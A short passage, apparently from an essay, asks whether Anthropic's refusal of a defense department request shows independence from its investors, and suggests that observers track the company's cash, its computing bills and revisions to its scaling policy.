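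A company's refusal is stronger evidence against investor influence if investors openly wanted the opposite, the company needed their money, and it had little to gain from publicity. Anthropic's stand against the defense department meets the first condition only in part, because the investors' interests are clearer than their requests, and it does not meet the second.

Anthropic has not yet had to make an expensive safety decision while short of money. With more than $200 billion in cash after the listing, it may not face one for some time. An observer can prepare by saving a copy of the current scaling policy, tracking the company's cash against its computing bills, and noting which investors could still withhold money they have promised. If the cash runs down in the same year that the policy is due for revision, comparing the old and new versions will be far more informative than it was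 in February 2026.
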